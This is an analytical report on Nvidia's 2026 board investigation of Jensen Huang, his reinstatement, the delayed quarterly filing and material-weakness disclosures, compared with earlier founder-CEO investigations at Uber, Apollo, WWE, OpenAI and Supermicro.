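Supporters had already started an online petition for Huang's reinstatement. Many current and former employees signed it, as did investors and Elon Musk, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia board unanimously reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026). Hanson reports that one of Huang's allies told the Financial Times they were rallying technology leaders to press the board and seek help from the White House. On November 20 Paul Graham, founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that "everyone in tech thinks the board made a huge mistake." He added that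 the directors were not in tech themselves, which is unfair to Jones, Seawell, Coxe and Stevens, who all made their careers in technology or in financing it.

Dan Ives, a Wall Street analyst who has long recommended Nvidia's stock, said on November 15 that major shareholders were also applying pressure, but he saw "no chance" that Huang would return. Those shareholders remain unnamed, so it is unclear how many votes they have. After the reinstatement, Ives said that the board had known it had no choice (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). He was confident both times, which suggests that outsiders had little idea what the directors were thinking.

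President Trump steadily became more supportive of Huang. On November 12 he wrote that only Tim Cook of Apple could replace Huang. On November 16 he told reporters that he would not mind seeing Huang back and Huang had learned "a big lesson." On Sunday, November 22, he posted that reinstatement would be best for both the company and the country, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026). Nvidia announced the reinstatement the next morning.

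Moments before the announcement, Trump told Liz Landers of PBS by phone that Huang was "back where he should be." When she asked what he meant, he said Huang would hopefully be back soon. Trump later said he had "convinced" the board.

Nvidia has confirmed only that it received input from senior levels of the government, and none of the directors responded when the Associated Press asked for comment. The call with Landers is good evidence that Trump knew what the board was about to do, but weaker evidence that he caused it. The directors, who were also watching the share price fall, may have decided for their own reasons and told the White House as a courtesy. Even so, a president who regulates Nvidia's exports had publicly asked for a particular chief executive and got him within a day, and the directors must have known that he would appear to have influenced them.

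### The three grounds for reinstatement

All ten directors voted to bring Huang back as president, chief executive and director. Nvidia said they did so because they were satisfied with his candor and his ability to lead, and because government input had made them confident that he posed no national security risk. A board can ordinarily fill an empty seat without a shareholder vote, so shareholders will not vote on Huang until the next annual meeting, which Nvidia usually holds in June.

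There was never much doubt about Huang's ability. Nvidia's revenue more than doubled from a year earlier to $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, when he was still in charge.

The finding about candor is much harder to accept, because the board based it on its own talks with Huang, who had kept the affair from it. The directors did not say they had asked Kim for any early findings. The finding would have carried some weight if Kim had checked even a few of Huang's statements against Huang's email and confirmed them.

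The directors had better reason to rely on the government about national security, because they cannot see classified evidence. But they did not say which officials they consulted or what they asked. The most specific public assurance came through Trump, who said Attorney General Todd Blanche had confirmed that officials had no evidence of Huang breaking the law. Trump also said there was no reason to believe Huang's return posed any risk to national security.

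Blanche's assurance concerns crime, but a chief executive can be a security risk without committing one. If a foreign agent became close to Huang and learned about his plans from ordinary conversation, Huang might have broken no law. The assurance may also become outdated, because Blanche's own department was still collecting evidence about Megaspeed, the company at the center of the case. The Commerce and Justice departments had confirmed on November 16 that Megaspeed was under criminal investigation, according to an AFP report that Lichtenberg cites.

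The source of the assurance is also a problem. Trump has a close personal relationship with Huang, according to the Associated Press, and was campaigning for his return while his administration was advising the board on whether it was safe. A written assessment from career intelligence officials would have been more convincing, and the board could have mentioned it without describing its contents. The directors may have received one, but they have not said so.

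### What happened to the share price

| Date | News | Nvidia's shares |
|---|---|---|
| November 9 | First trading day after the board opened the investigation | Down as much as 8.8%, and about 4.3% at the close |
| November 12 | Huang's resignation | Down 12% to 14% at the open, and about 4% around midday |
| November 17 | Quarterly results, and the refusal to reinstate him | Up nearly 5% in after-hours trading, to roughly $163 |
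| November 23 | Reinstatement | Up 29% just before the open, and roughly 34% in midday trading |

The range for the fall in Nvidia's share price at the open on November 12 comes from Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026), which cites NBC News for the lower figure and the Associated Press for the higher one. Nvidia's market value dropped below $4 trillion that day.

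Investors did not obviously punish the refusal on November 17. Nvidia's shares rose that evening, but the company had also just beaten Wall Street's revenue estimates by about $7 billion, which would normally lift the price regardless of who was in charge. According to Nolan, a sharp sell-off came later in the week and spread to other AI companies. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 5% when Huang returned.

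Nvidia's share price rose many times more on Huang's return, on November 23, than it had fallen on his departure, at midday on November 12. Part of the rise must have reversed the sell-off in between, rather than reflecting what investors thought Huang was worth. That sell-off had several possible causes. Nvidia invests in many of the AI companies that buy its chips, and some investors feared that this support would weaken without Huang. On November 17 Kress said that the company was "rigorously evaluating" future investments, commitments and guarantees. The Wall Street Journal had reported that day that the SEC was opening its inquiry.

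The government's statements probably contributed to the rally as well. Investors learned at almost the same time that Huang was back and that the president and the attorney general saw no evidence against him, which made severe penalties for Nvidia look less likely. A share price can also rise because investors expect a board to go easy on its chief executive, so the rally is poor evidence that the board was right to act before Kim had finished.

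The rally showed the directors what removing Huang a second time might cost shareholders, including themselves. By midday the stock had risen 34%. If Jones still owned the 7.0 million shares he held in March, and the starting price was between $120 and $160, his stake had gained between $290 million and $380 million.

### The case for reinstating Huang before the investigation ended

Huang's supporters argue mainly that the company was suffering without him. Ives said the board had to reinstate him for the sake of the whole US technology sector, and Trump said the American economy needed him at Nvidia. The sell-off gives their argument some support, as does Nvidia's position at the time. The company was searching for a successor, one person was doing the two most important management jobs, and there was no public end date for the investigation. An investigation can take many months, and talented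 engineers with other offers could leave in that time.

But Huang had been gone for less than two weeks, and Nvidia had reported no lost customers, missed deliveries or wave of departures. While Kress was in charge, it had raised its forecast of revenue growth for the next fiscal year from 70% to about 75%. The argument about harm is based mostly on what investors feared would happen later, and the board gave Kress almost no time to show whether they were right.

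The government's assurance, if taken at face value, would be a good reason to bring Huang back. The board's greatest worry on November 8 was a foreign intelligence effort, and no one is better placed than the government to judge how far it got. Hanson also notes that no public evidence establishes that Huang knowingly helped Chinese intelligence. It would be unfair to keep him out indefinitely over an allegation whose evidence he may never see.

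A more practical reason to reinstate Huang is that Nvidia has much more power over a serving chief executive than over a former one, who can refuse to answer Kim's questions. But Huang had already promised to cooperate on November 17, when he had no job at the company, and he made the same promise when he returned. The board could also have made any departure payment conditional on his cooperation, so it did not need to reinstate him to secure that cooperation.

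### The case against

Huang's return creates a serious problem for Kim's witnesses. Between November 12 and 23, employees could have spoken to Kim believing that Huang had gone for good, and nobody outside the investigation knows how many did. Any who did now work for Huang again. Others who had planned to speak may have changed their minds, because the board's public assurance about who would run the company had lasted six days.

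The petition makes this worse because current Nvidia staff have signed it, and anyone who can read the list can also see who hasn't. An employee who didn't sign may simply dislike petitions, but could reasonably wonder whether Huang would see it that way.

Peter Cohan, who teaches management at Babson College, told the Associated Press that the board was endangering the company by giving in to Trump. He said Huang has now seen "that he can do anything he wants, and he will get away with it." Kathleen Day, a lecturer at Johns Hopkins Carey Business School, called it "crazy" to bow to pressure and bring back someone who had damaged the company's reputation. She thinks shareholders should demand a new board.

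Cohan's prediction may be too strong, because Kim could still find something that the directors cannot ignore. But the members of the investigation committee, who could have abstained on November 23, joined the rest of the board in vouching for Huang. Many people will now see a report that clears Huang as the expected result, even if Kim's work is excellent, so returning early also hurts Huang.

Critics of the political intervention have different concerns. Daniel Kinderman, a political scientist at the University of Delaware, called the episode a mark of "crony capitalism" and worried that it would encourage politicians to interfere more aggressively in companies. He argued that independent directors are of little use if a sitting president tells them what to do. Rob Bonta, the California attorney general, said that Trump's intervention "does not bode well" for impartial federal law enforcement.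 Bonta's office, which is not bound by Blanche's assurance, is asking Nvidia whether advanced chips or confidential information reached China and whether the company misled the public.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, who is due to take over the Banking Committee, called Huang's reinstatement "reckless." Senator Kirsten Gillibrand said that a boardroom vote "does not resolve a national security risk" and wanted Huang and the directors to testify in public. Both senators are Democrats, but elected Republicans criticized the decision too.

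The case for waiting is stronger. The board could have kept Kress as interim chief executive, asked Kim to investigate first whether Huang had passed on secrets or intervened for Megaspeed, and decided whether to reinstate Huang once it had Kim's answer. If even a month's delay seemed likely to hurt the share price too much, the board could have reinstated Huang with restrictions that protected the investigation.

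### Safeguards after his return

Nvidia has announced some protections. Jones remains chair, which gives Huang less formal control over the board's agenda than a chief executive who is also chair would have. The investigation committee is to finish its work, and Trump himself said that Nvidia should continue to examine its compliance with export controls. Nvidia has also promised to keep cooperating with government investigations and is looking for a chief compliance officer.

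The National Security and Export Control Committee is the most substantial of these measures, but Nvidia created it on November 17, when the board did not intend to bring Huang back. Hanson reports that Suzanne Nora Johnson chairs the committee and that Stephen Neal and John Dabiri are its other members. Neal and Dabiri, but not Nora Johnson, were on the nominating committee in June, when it was responsible for trade compliance.

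Nvidia's trade compliance and national security teams hold much of what Kim needs to know about Megaspeed. They were to report both to the new committee and to Kress as interim chief executive, according to Telecompaper's *Nvidia sets up new National Security, Export Control Oversight Committee*. If they report to whoever is chief executive, they now report to Huang while Kim is still investigating. Nvidia has not said whether it changed the reporting line when Huang returned. It could have the teams report only to the committee until Kim has finished.

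Nvidia also has not announced any recusal by Huang. As far as the public knows, he can take part in decisions about Megaspeed, export licenses and the company's replies to government investigators. He can also decide on the pay and promotion of people who have given evidence about him. The board could have Jones or the compensation committee make those pay and promotion decisions for anyone on a list that Kim keeps confidential.

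Nvidia has announced no special protection for witnesses either. Federal law forbids listed companies to punish employees for reporting what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud, but it less clearly protects someone who tells Kim about a personal relationship or a suspicious shipment. The directors could at least promise publicly that nobody will suffer for talking to Kim, and name a director employees can complain to.

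What Huang agreed to in return for his job is also unknown. The directors could have required him to resign again and give up unvested stock if Kim found he had misled them. BP's board had that kind of leverage over Looney because it left his pay undecided until it knew more. If Nvidia's directors took no such precaution, they will have to negotiate with Huang after Kim reports, when he will again be running the company.

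## Reporting what is found: internal controls and the delayed quarterly report

Nvidia has to report to its shareholders every quarter, whether or not Kim has finished the investigation. Because of that duty, its late-filing notice to the SEC on the evening of Friday, December 4, disclosed the first official findings about how its senior managers had behaved.

### What a company must disclose while an investigation is open

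US law requires a listed company to file reports at fixed intervals. It must also make an extra filing within four business days of certain events, such as a chief executive's departure or a decision that investors can no longer rely on the company's financial statements. Opening an internal investigation is not one of these events, so Nvidia's directors announced theirs voluntarily.

A company that does speak cannot leave out facts if the omission would make its words misleading. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not break the main rule against misleading investors, but a half-truth can. If Kim told the committee that secrets had leaked, for example, Nvidia could not repeat its November 8 reassurance in its next report.

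In its quarterly report, Form 10-Q, the company must give its latest figures and describe important legal proceedings and any significant change in the risks it faces. It must also record a loss, such as a fine, if the loss is probable and the company can estimate it, and describe any loss that is reasonably possible.

It is not always clear whether a company must disclose a government investigation. In 2012 a federal judge in Manhattan found that Goldman Sachs did not have to reveal that SEC staff were considering charges against it. But a company risks liability if it describes a problem as hypothetical when it has already happened. In 2021 the federal appeals court that covers California let shareholders sue Google's parent, Alphabet, for warning of possible privacy failures without mentioning one that its managers allegedly knew about. The Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia over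 chip smuggling, according to a Yahoo Finance report relayed in MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026). If that is right, Nvidia should not merely tell investors that it might face such an investigation.

Nvidia can keep Kim's interview notes, his witnesses' names and his tentative conclusions private, and no rule requires it to publish his final report. But secrecy can make it harder for Nvidia to buy its own stock. In the quarter that ended in October, it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and stock purchases, and its board has authorized it to buy about $227 billion more. A company that buys its shares while it knows something important that the sellers don't may be liable for insider trading, unless it arranged the purchases beforehand. This risk grows as Kim tells the directors more that Nvidia hasn't disclosed.

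### Internal control and material weakness

Internal control over financial reporting is the set of procedures that gives a company reasonable assurance that its accounts are accurate. Many are mundane, such as requiring a second person to approve a large payment. After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires managers to assess these controls every year. At large companies, the outside auditor also gives its own opinion on them.

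The framework Nvidia uses for this assessment starts with the control environment, meaning the standards of conduct a company's leaders set and whether those leaders follow them. Senior people can override almost any other control, and an employee who sees them ignore the rules is less likely to question an odd invoice.

A material weakness is a flaw, or a combination of flaws, in a company's internal controls that creates a reasonable possibility that the company will not prevent or catch a significant error in its accounts in time. A material weakness can exist even if no error has happened. If a company has even one, its managers cannot conclude that its controls are effective.

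### How the quarterly report came to be late

Large companies have 40 days after a quarter ends to file their quarterly report. Nvidia's quarter ended on October 25, so its report was due on December 4. A company that cannot meet the deadline must submit a late-filing notice, Form 12b-25, within one business day and explain the reasons in reasonable detail. If it then files the report within five calendar days, the SEC treats the report as on time. Nvidia's extension runs to Wednesday, December 9. The company had not filed by December 6 but said it would file within the extension.

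If Nvidia misses that date, Nasdaq will send it a deficiency notice and can give it up to six months from the original deadline to file the report. For about a year, Nvidia would also be unable to use a short form when it sells new securities to the public. That matters less to Nvidia, which earned $65.3 billion last quarter, than it would to a company that needs to raise money.

The last such delay was in 2006, when Nvidia was reviewing how it had granted stock options. MarketWatch reports that the company filed several weeks late, risked losing its Nasdaq listing and had to correct three years of accounts. Huang was chief executive then, and Coxe, Jones and Seawell were directors.

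Investors had some warning this time. Nvidia normally files its report on the day it announces its results, but on November 17 it promised the report only "in the coming weeks." Michelle Leder, who studies company filings for a living, pointed out the change in footnoted*'s *Nvidia breaks its cycle…* (2026). She found that in the last exception, in May 2024, the report came a week after the results. She also noted that Nvidia had added the investigation to the uncertainties listed at the end of its results, and guessed that the report would contain new warnings about it.

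On December 1, Kress told a UBS technology conference that Nvidia was "well into completing our 10-Q," according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026). She said the company still expected to file on time but needed to work through "a little bit more of our risks." She signed the late-filing notice three days later.

Kress's remark may not have been misleading, since she was describing an expectation and Huang was still answering House members' questions that day. Nvidia later cited the congressional hearings as one reason for reviewing its disclosures. But the unreported relationships and the mishandled complaints about Puri did not arise in those three days. If Kress knew that the accountants were still examining them, she should have said that the date was uncertain.

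### What Nvidia admitted about its managers

In the notice, Nvidia said that it had not maintained an effective control environment because senior management "failed to set an appropriate tone at the top." It based this on the managers' failure to report their relationships. The rule they broke, quoted by AsiaOne, requires people to disclose any relationship that creates or could appear to create a conflict of interest, so an executive's own belief that there is no conflict does not excuse him from disclosing it.

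A secret relationship can affect a company's accounting. An executive close to someone at a customer could offer that customer better prices, earlier deliveries or more time to pay, and the people who record the sale need to know about such terms. Companies must also disclose certain dealings worth more than $120,000 in which an executive or a close relative has a material interest. Gerut reports that Puri's wife, a former Supermicro executive, now runs ChronoScale, a data center developer that relies heavily on Nvidia's chips. This does not mean any sale was improper, but Nvidia's accountants could check for a conflict only if they knew about it.

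Nvidia's other admission concerns its Speak Up Hotline, which employees use to report suspected misconduct. In a passage that Bomey quotes, the company said that the "outcomes of prior reports" about the former executive had not reached the appropriate personnel. The word "outcomes" suggests that someone looked into the complaints and reached a conclusion. The policy did not specify when staff had to escalate such matters, even if they involved executive officers or the accounts.

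That gap is partly the board's fault. Sarbanes-Oxley makes the audit committee responsible for procedures for handling complaints about accounting and controls. Nvidia's audit committee, which Seawell chairs, should have noticed that the hotline policy had no clear rule for serious cases. In the passages the press has quoted, Nvidia blames senior management for the poor tone and does not mention the committee.

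It also did not name the managers who set that tone. Huang must be one of them, given the affairs he has admitted. The board's November finding that he was candid could still be right if he told the directors then what he had previously hidden, but the December admission makes the board's praise look generous.

Nvidia will also have difficulty proving that it has fixed the problem. It can write a better hotline policy in a week, but an auditor will want to see the new rules work for some time before accepting that the weakness is gone. The tone at the top, which Huang does more than anyone else at Nvidia to set, is even harder to test.

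### Which earlier reports are affected

On December 3, the day Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia decided that investors should no longer rely on its earlier conclusions about its controls. MarketWatch attributes the decision to the board's audit committee. According to Inquisitr, which produces its stories with AI tools, the company made it after talks with the committee. Inquisitr also gives the fullest list of the earlier conclusions.

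| Report | Conclusions withdrawn | Financial figures |
|---|---|---|
| Annual report, year to January 25, 2026 | Management's on internal control and on disclosure controls; PwC's on internal control | Unchanged |
| Quarterly report, quarter to April 26 | Management's on disclosure controls | Unchanged |
| Quarterly report, quarter to July 26 | Management's on disclosure controls | Unchanged |
| Quarterly report, quarter to October 25 | None, as Nvidia has not filed it | Announced on November 17; full report due by December 9 |

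Disclosure controls are the procedures that bring information to the people who decide what a company must publish. They cover matters outside the accounts, such as lawsuits, and management assesses them every quarter. Inquisitr does not date the two quarterly reports, but Nvidia had filed only two since its annual report, the later one on August 26.

Huang and Kress had to certify each of the earlier reports. There is no public evidence that Kress knew about the unreported relationships when she did so, but Huang knew about his own.

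PwC had agreed with management that Nvidia's controls were effective as of January 25. Nvidia has withdrawn that opinion, but not PwC's opinion on the financial statements. An auditor has little chance of discovering an affair that both people are hiding, and PwC depended partly on assurances from the managers concerned. The hotline reports about Puri raise a harder question for PwC, because auditors commonly ask about complaints against executives, but it is unclear whether the reports came in before the audit ended. Companies in this position often amend their annual reports to include a new assessment by management and an adverse opinion on controls from the auditor.

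Nvidia said the weaknesses had not caused a misstatement in results it had already issued, but warned that they could cause one in future. Nvidia can still adjust the latest quarter's figures before it files, so they are less final than those in the earlier reports.

The assurance about past results is weak evidence of whether Nvidia broke export rules. Auditors often start by checking whether an error exceeds about 5% of pretax profit. Nvidia's operating income last quarter was $77.5 billion, so by that rough test an error would need to approach $4 billion to count as significant. Illegal sales worth several hundred million dollars could fall well below that. But the SEC tells companies not to rely on size alone and to consider, for instance, whether a small error conceals an unlawful transaction.

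### The shipments in Taiwan and the spying allegation

Nvidia is checking whether the shipments in Taiwan affect its accounts and whether they comply with US rules. Published descriptions of the notice do not give the buyers, dates or value of the shipments. Many shipments there are routine, because Taiwanese companies make Nvidia's processors and build them into servers. US export controls still apply, since they cover chips made abroad with American technology. A sale in Taiwan could break the rules if, for example, Nvidia knew that the buyer would send the chips on to China without a license.

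If the committee finds a violation, Nvidia may have to set money aside for a fine or reconsider how it recorded the sale. In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for shipping about $1.1 billion worth of drives to Huawei, a Chinese technology company, in breach of US export controls. The same fine would be less than 0.5% of Nvidia's profit last quarter. The legal maximum is higher, at twice the value of the sales. The government can also restrict a company's right to export, which would hurt Nvidia much more.

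So far, Nvidia has announced a review but has not reported a violation. A company may recheck old sales because it has learned something new about a buyer or because its lawyers now read a rule differently. The reported parts of the notice do not connect the Taiwan shipments with Megaspeed, Alice Huang or Supermicro, although MarketWatch notes that the US government has accused one of Supermicro's co-founders of involvement in chip smuggling.

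Nvidia's admissions about its managers are strong evidence because the company had every reason to avoid making them, but they do not indicate that anyone spied on it. Jensen Huang would have broken the same reporting rule whether or not Alice Huang had a connection to any government. According to AsiaOne, he told senators that he did not believe she was a Chinese intelligence asset and that he had learned of the suspicions only from the media.

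An undisclosed affair can make an executive easier to blackmail, which is a good reason to have the rule. Kim and the government have to determine whether anyone took advantage of this one. The House Intelligence Committee will question Huang at a classified hearing on December 10. Nvidia's extension ends the day before, so a quarterly report filed on time cannot reflect his answers.

### How investors and accountants responded

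Nvidia's shares fell 7.8% in regular trading on December 4. Investors were probably reacting to a Semafor report that the filing would be late, and perhaps also to Huang's Senate testimony the day before. They could not have been reacting to the findings in the notice, because Nvidia released it after the market closed.

After-hours trading is a better guide to what investors thought of the notice, although fewer people trade then and prices are less reliable. The shares were down a little over 1% when Bomey published at about 5:20 p.m. in New York. MarketWatch reported a loss of 3.5% about 50 minutes later, and Gerut reported roughly 4% by 7:45 p.m. By then the stock was almost 45% below its October 6 record, according to Inquisitr. The week before, S&P Global Ratings had put Nvidia's credit rating on watch for a possible downgrade because Huang's departure and return had exposed weaknesses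 in management and board oversight.

The specialists who spoke to MarketWatch were fairly calm. Olga Usvyatsky, an accounting analyst, had expected a material weakness and called the notice "unusually informative." Dorothy Lund, a law professor at Columbia University, considered the delay a "pretty unusual step" for such a large company. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, thought the absence of a misstatement "appears to remove the bigger risk."

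Usvyatsky's comment reflects well on Nvidia. Some companies reveal far too little in these notices, and in 2021 the SEC fined eight companies for failing to mention that they expected to correct their accounts. Luria is right that a correction to past results would have been worse, but it is too early to rule one out because Nvidia has not finished checking whether the Taiwan shipments affect its figures.

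### The new compliance officer

Nvidia created the post of chief compliance officer in November. Whoever takes it will oversee export control policies and make sure the company meets its national security obligations.

Having the compliance officer report to the board's nominating committee should help with the failure Nvidia found in its hotline. An officer who works for the chief executive may be tempted to quietly settle a complaint about one of the chief executive's close colleagues, while one who reports to a board committee can take the result straight to the directors. The Justice Department looks for that kind of access when it judges a company's compliance program. Nvidia has not disclosed whether Huang will have any say in the officer's pay or dismissal.

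The new post does less to address the unreported relationships, because Nvidia's executives already had a duty to disclose them and did not. The officer could ask every executive to sign an annual declaration and compare the answers with complaints to the hotline. Executives would then find it harder to hide a relationship, and the company could more easily punish any who did.

Nvidia has yet to fill the post, and a good candidate might well want to know what Kim has found before accepting.

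## How other boards investigated founder-CEOs

Between 2017 and 2024, five other companies investigated founders, or the managers working under them, and published enough about the investigations to compare them with Nvidia's. Uber, the ride-hailing company co-founded by Travis Kalanick, hired lawyers after a former engineer wrote about sexual harassment there. Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, examined co-founder Leon Black's dealings with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The wrestling company WWE investigated secret settlements that Vince McMahon had signed. OpenAI reviewed its firing of Sam Altman. Supermicro, which Charles Liang had co-founded and still ran, looked into its auditor's doubts about the company.

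McMahon is a founder only in a loose sense, since he bought the business from his father in 1982 and expanded it from a regional company into a national one. McDonald's is not on the list because Steve Easterbrook did not found it.

| Company and founder | What set it off | Directors in charge | Law firm | Founder's position | Length | What the company published | What followed | Whether later events bore it out |
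|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Travis Kalanick (2017) | A former engineer's blog post | A special committee, whose members Uber did not name in the published recommendations | Covington & Burling | In post; went on leave when the recommendations came out | Just under 4 months | Recommendations without findings | Kalanick resigned a week later | Largely: a federal agency reached similar conclusions about harassment |
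| Apollo, Leon Black (2020 to 2021) | Press reports of payments to Epstein | Its conflicts committee, including Michael Ducey, A.B. Krongard and Pauline Richards | Dechert | In post | 3 months | The lawyers' full memorandum | Black gave up the chief executive's job, then the chair | Partly: a senator later gave a higher total for the payments |
| WWE, Vince McMahon (2022 to 2023) | Anonymous tips to directors about a settlement | A special committee of independent directors | Simpson Thacher & Bartlett | Stepped aside in June 2022, resigned in July | About 7 months | Accounting results, but no report | McMahon used his votes to return in January 2023 | Yes, on the accounts: the SEC made similar findings |
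| OpenAI, Sam Altman (2023 to 2024) | The board's removal of Altman | Bret Taylor and Larry Summers | WilmerHale | Chief executive, but not a director | 3 months | A summary | Altman rejoined the board | Disputed by people who had removed him |
| Supermicro, Charles Liang (2024) | The auditor's concerns | Susie Giordano alone | Cooley | In post | Just over 3 months | A detailed press release | New accounting chief; search for a finance chief | Criminal charges in 2026 badly weakened the export findings |
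| Nvidia, Jensen Huang (2026) | Press reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him | The investigation committee, whose members Nvidia has not named | Wachtell | In post, then out for less than two weeks, then back | Open after 4 weeks | Short statements and a late-filing notice | Nothing final | Too early to judge |

Nvidia's investigation is not slow by these standards. At the same pace, Kim would finish between February and June 2027. But Nvidia's financial year ends on January 31, and its annual report is due around April 1. That report has to include PwC's opinion on the company's controls. If Kim takes as long as WWE's lawyers did, PwC will have to form its opinion without his final conclusions, or Nvidia may file late again.

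### Altman's return before OpenAI's review

OpenAI's board removed Altman on November 17, 2023, because he had not been "consistently candid" with its directors, as Fortune (2023) reported. Nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave, and the board agreed to take him back four days after removing him. Under the agreement, Adam D'Angelo was the only director who had removed Altman to stay on the board, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him.

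Taylor and Summers then served as the review committee. They interviewed several law firms and chose WilmerHale on December 8, according to an OpenAI update. By then Altman had been running the company again for more than a week.

This put the committee in much the same position as Nvidia's. Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the deal that gave Altman his job back, so it would have been awkward for them to conclude that he should not have it. In March 2024 they recommended that the board endorse the decision to rehire him, and it did. Nvidia's committee members are in a more awkward position because they voted for Huang's return themselves.

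OpenAI kept Altman off its board until WilmerHale had finished, whereas Huang regained his seat on Nvidia's board the day he returned. Altman still had authority over the employees WilmerHale wanted to interview, but he could not vote on the committee's powers or claim a director's right to see legal advice. Nvidia could have taken the same precaution with little downside.

WilmerHale's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published only a summary of their report (OODA Loop, 2024). In it, OpenAI attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board rather than to worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal."

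A board may dismiss a chief executive for many reasons, but very few kinds of conduct oblige it to. Altman could therefore have misled OpenAI's directors several times and still have met WilmerHale's test, which was whether his conduct required his removal. In its summary, OpenAI gave no example of anything he had told the directors and did not address whether it was true. If Nvidia announces next year that Huang's conduct did not require his removal, shareholders will know no more about his candor than they do now.

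Published criticism has mostly targeted the directors who fired Altman. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, reported WilmerHale's conclusion that they had acted without a full inquiry, had not let him address their concerns, and had not realized how much they would destabilize the company. Nvidia's directors opened an investigation before Huang left. But they accepted his resignation three days later and took him back before they had any findings, so a critic could say they acted too early both times.

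Helen Toner, a former director who helped remove Altman, said on a podcast in May 2024 that he had withheld information from the board for years and in some cases lied to it. Taylor replied that the review had found no safety concern behind the firing, but he did not address whether Altman had misled the board. In 2025 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who also helped remove Altman, testified in a lawsuit that he had written a 52-page memo for the directors accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying.

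Neither account proves that Altman lied, and Sutskever said publicly within days of the firing that he regretted his part in it. But OpenAI never published the evidence, so it cannot use the review to settle the dispute.

### How McMahon's settlements became an accounting problem

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2022 that WWE's directors had begun investigating McMahon that April after receiving anonymous tips, with Simpson Thacher & Bartlett as their law firm. They were investigating an allegation that he had secretly agreed to pay $3 million to a departing employee with whom he had had an affair, according to Fortune (2022). McMahon stepped aside as chairman and chief executive and promised to cooperate. His daughter Stephanie took over temporarily, which probably didn't make it much easier for employees to talk about him. He resigned from all his posts on July 22.

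By then the lawyers had found other agreements that WWE's accountants had never seen. McMahon had promised people $14.6 million between 2006 and 2022. The company then identified another $5 million in payments he had made in 2007 and 2009, unrelated to the original allegations, according to the filing quoted in *WWE confirms end of investigation into Vince McMahon* (2022).

McMahon paid, or was going to pay, all of this himself. WWE still had to record the $19.6 million as its own expense, because SEC guidance treats certain costs that a main shareholder pays on a company's behalf as the company's costs. The guidance is meant to stop a company's accounts from looking better just because its owner paid some of its bills. McMahon's secrecy therefore made WWE's accounts inaccurate.

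WWE filed its quarterly report late as a result. In July, it warned that it might miss its August 9 target, according to NoDQ's *WWE 8-K filing identifies $14.6 million in "unreported expenses" from Vince McMahon*. It filed on Monday, August 15, the last day allowed under the standard five-day extension because the fifth day was a Sunday.

In that report, WWE disclosed several material weaknesses and gave an explanation very similar to Nvidia's. *WWE EXPLAINS HOW THEY WILL REPAIR THE ISSUES THAT ALLOWED VINCE MCMAHON* (Johnson, 2022) quotes the company describing the "tone from executive management" as "insufficient." WWE added that it had not designed its controls to adequately account for one man being chairman, chief executive and controlling shareholder. At both companies, executives had kept something personal from the people who needed to know about it.

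WWE's plan for improving the tone at the top included new co-chief executives. The change was imperfect because one of them was McMahon's daughter, but McMahon, who was responsible, had left. Nvidia can't point to a similar change because it brought Huang back 11 days before it disclosed its own weaknesses.

Nvidia could more easily copy another part of the plan. WWE's senior executives already signed internal statements each quarter supporting the accounts, and the company decided to add a line confirming that they had reported every agreement to the accounting department. Nvidia could put its executives' declarations about relationships in similar statements.

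WWE concluded that the errors were not material to its published accounts but revised the accounts anyway. But more than two years later, the SEC's *Vince McMahon, Former CEO of WWE, Charged for Failure to Disclose* (2025) reported that two of the agreements had led to material misstatements, which overstated WWE's net income by about 8% in 2018 and 1.7% in 2021. The SEC also found that McMahon had signed letters to WWE's auditor that omitted the agreements.

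McMahon settled without admitting or denying the findings. He paid a $400,000 penalty and returned about $1.3 million to WWE under a provision that lets the SEC recover a chief executive's bonuses and stock profits when misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts. Huang faces no such claim unless Nvidia has to correct its accounts. Nvidia says its weaknesses caused no misstatement, but this is only the company's own view, and the SEC rejected WWE's initial view of its accounts after reviewing them.

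The directors ended their investigation in November 2022 without publishing a report. The following month McMahon, who still held about 80% of the votes, asked to come back, and the board unanimously refused. In January 2023 he used his votes to remove three directors and put himself and two allies on the board, which then made him executive chairman.

The government also continued investigating after WWE closed its own investigation. Federal agents served McMahon with a search warrant that July, and WWE disclosed demands for documents from law enforcement and regulators, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. He left WWE for good in January 2024 after a former employee sued him, alleging sexual abuse, which he denied.

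WWE's directors refused to take McMahon back, but he had enough votes to overrule them. Huang doesn't have enough votes to overrule Nvidia's directors, so they could have kept him out regardless of how the president or the stock market reacted.

### What Apollo and Uber published

Apollo was much more open than OpenAI or WWE. Black asked for the review himself at a board meeting on October 20, 2020, after press reports about how much he had paid Epstein. The conflicts committee interviewed several law firms and chose Dechert that same afternoon, according to AARC's *Law firm Dechert is selected to examine private-equity firm CEO's dealings* (2020). Because the committee chose so quickly, somebody had probably drawn up a list of firms before Black made his request.

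Three months later, Dechert gave the committee a 22-page memorandum. Apollo filed it publicly with the SEC and summarized it in a press release. In the release, Apollo Global Management (2021) reported that it had never hired Epstein, that Black had paid him for genuine tax and estate advice, and that Dechert had found no evidence that Black was involved in Epstein's crimes. Apollo described the findings as consistent with what it and Black had said before.

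Apollo's list of key findings leaves out how much Black had paid Epstein. The full memorandum, Dechert's *Investigation Of Epstein/Black Relationship And Any Relationship Between Epstein and Apollo* (2021), gives a total of $158 million for work from 2012 to 2017. Business Insider's *Billionaire Apollo CEO Leon Black to resign after investigation* pointed out that this was more than the public had known about. If Apollo had published only its key findings, investors might never have learned the most important number in the report.

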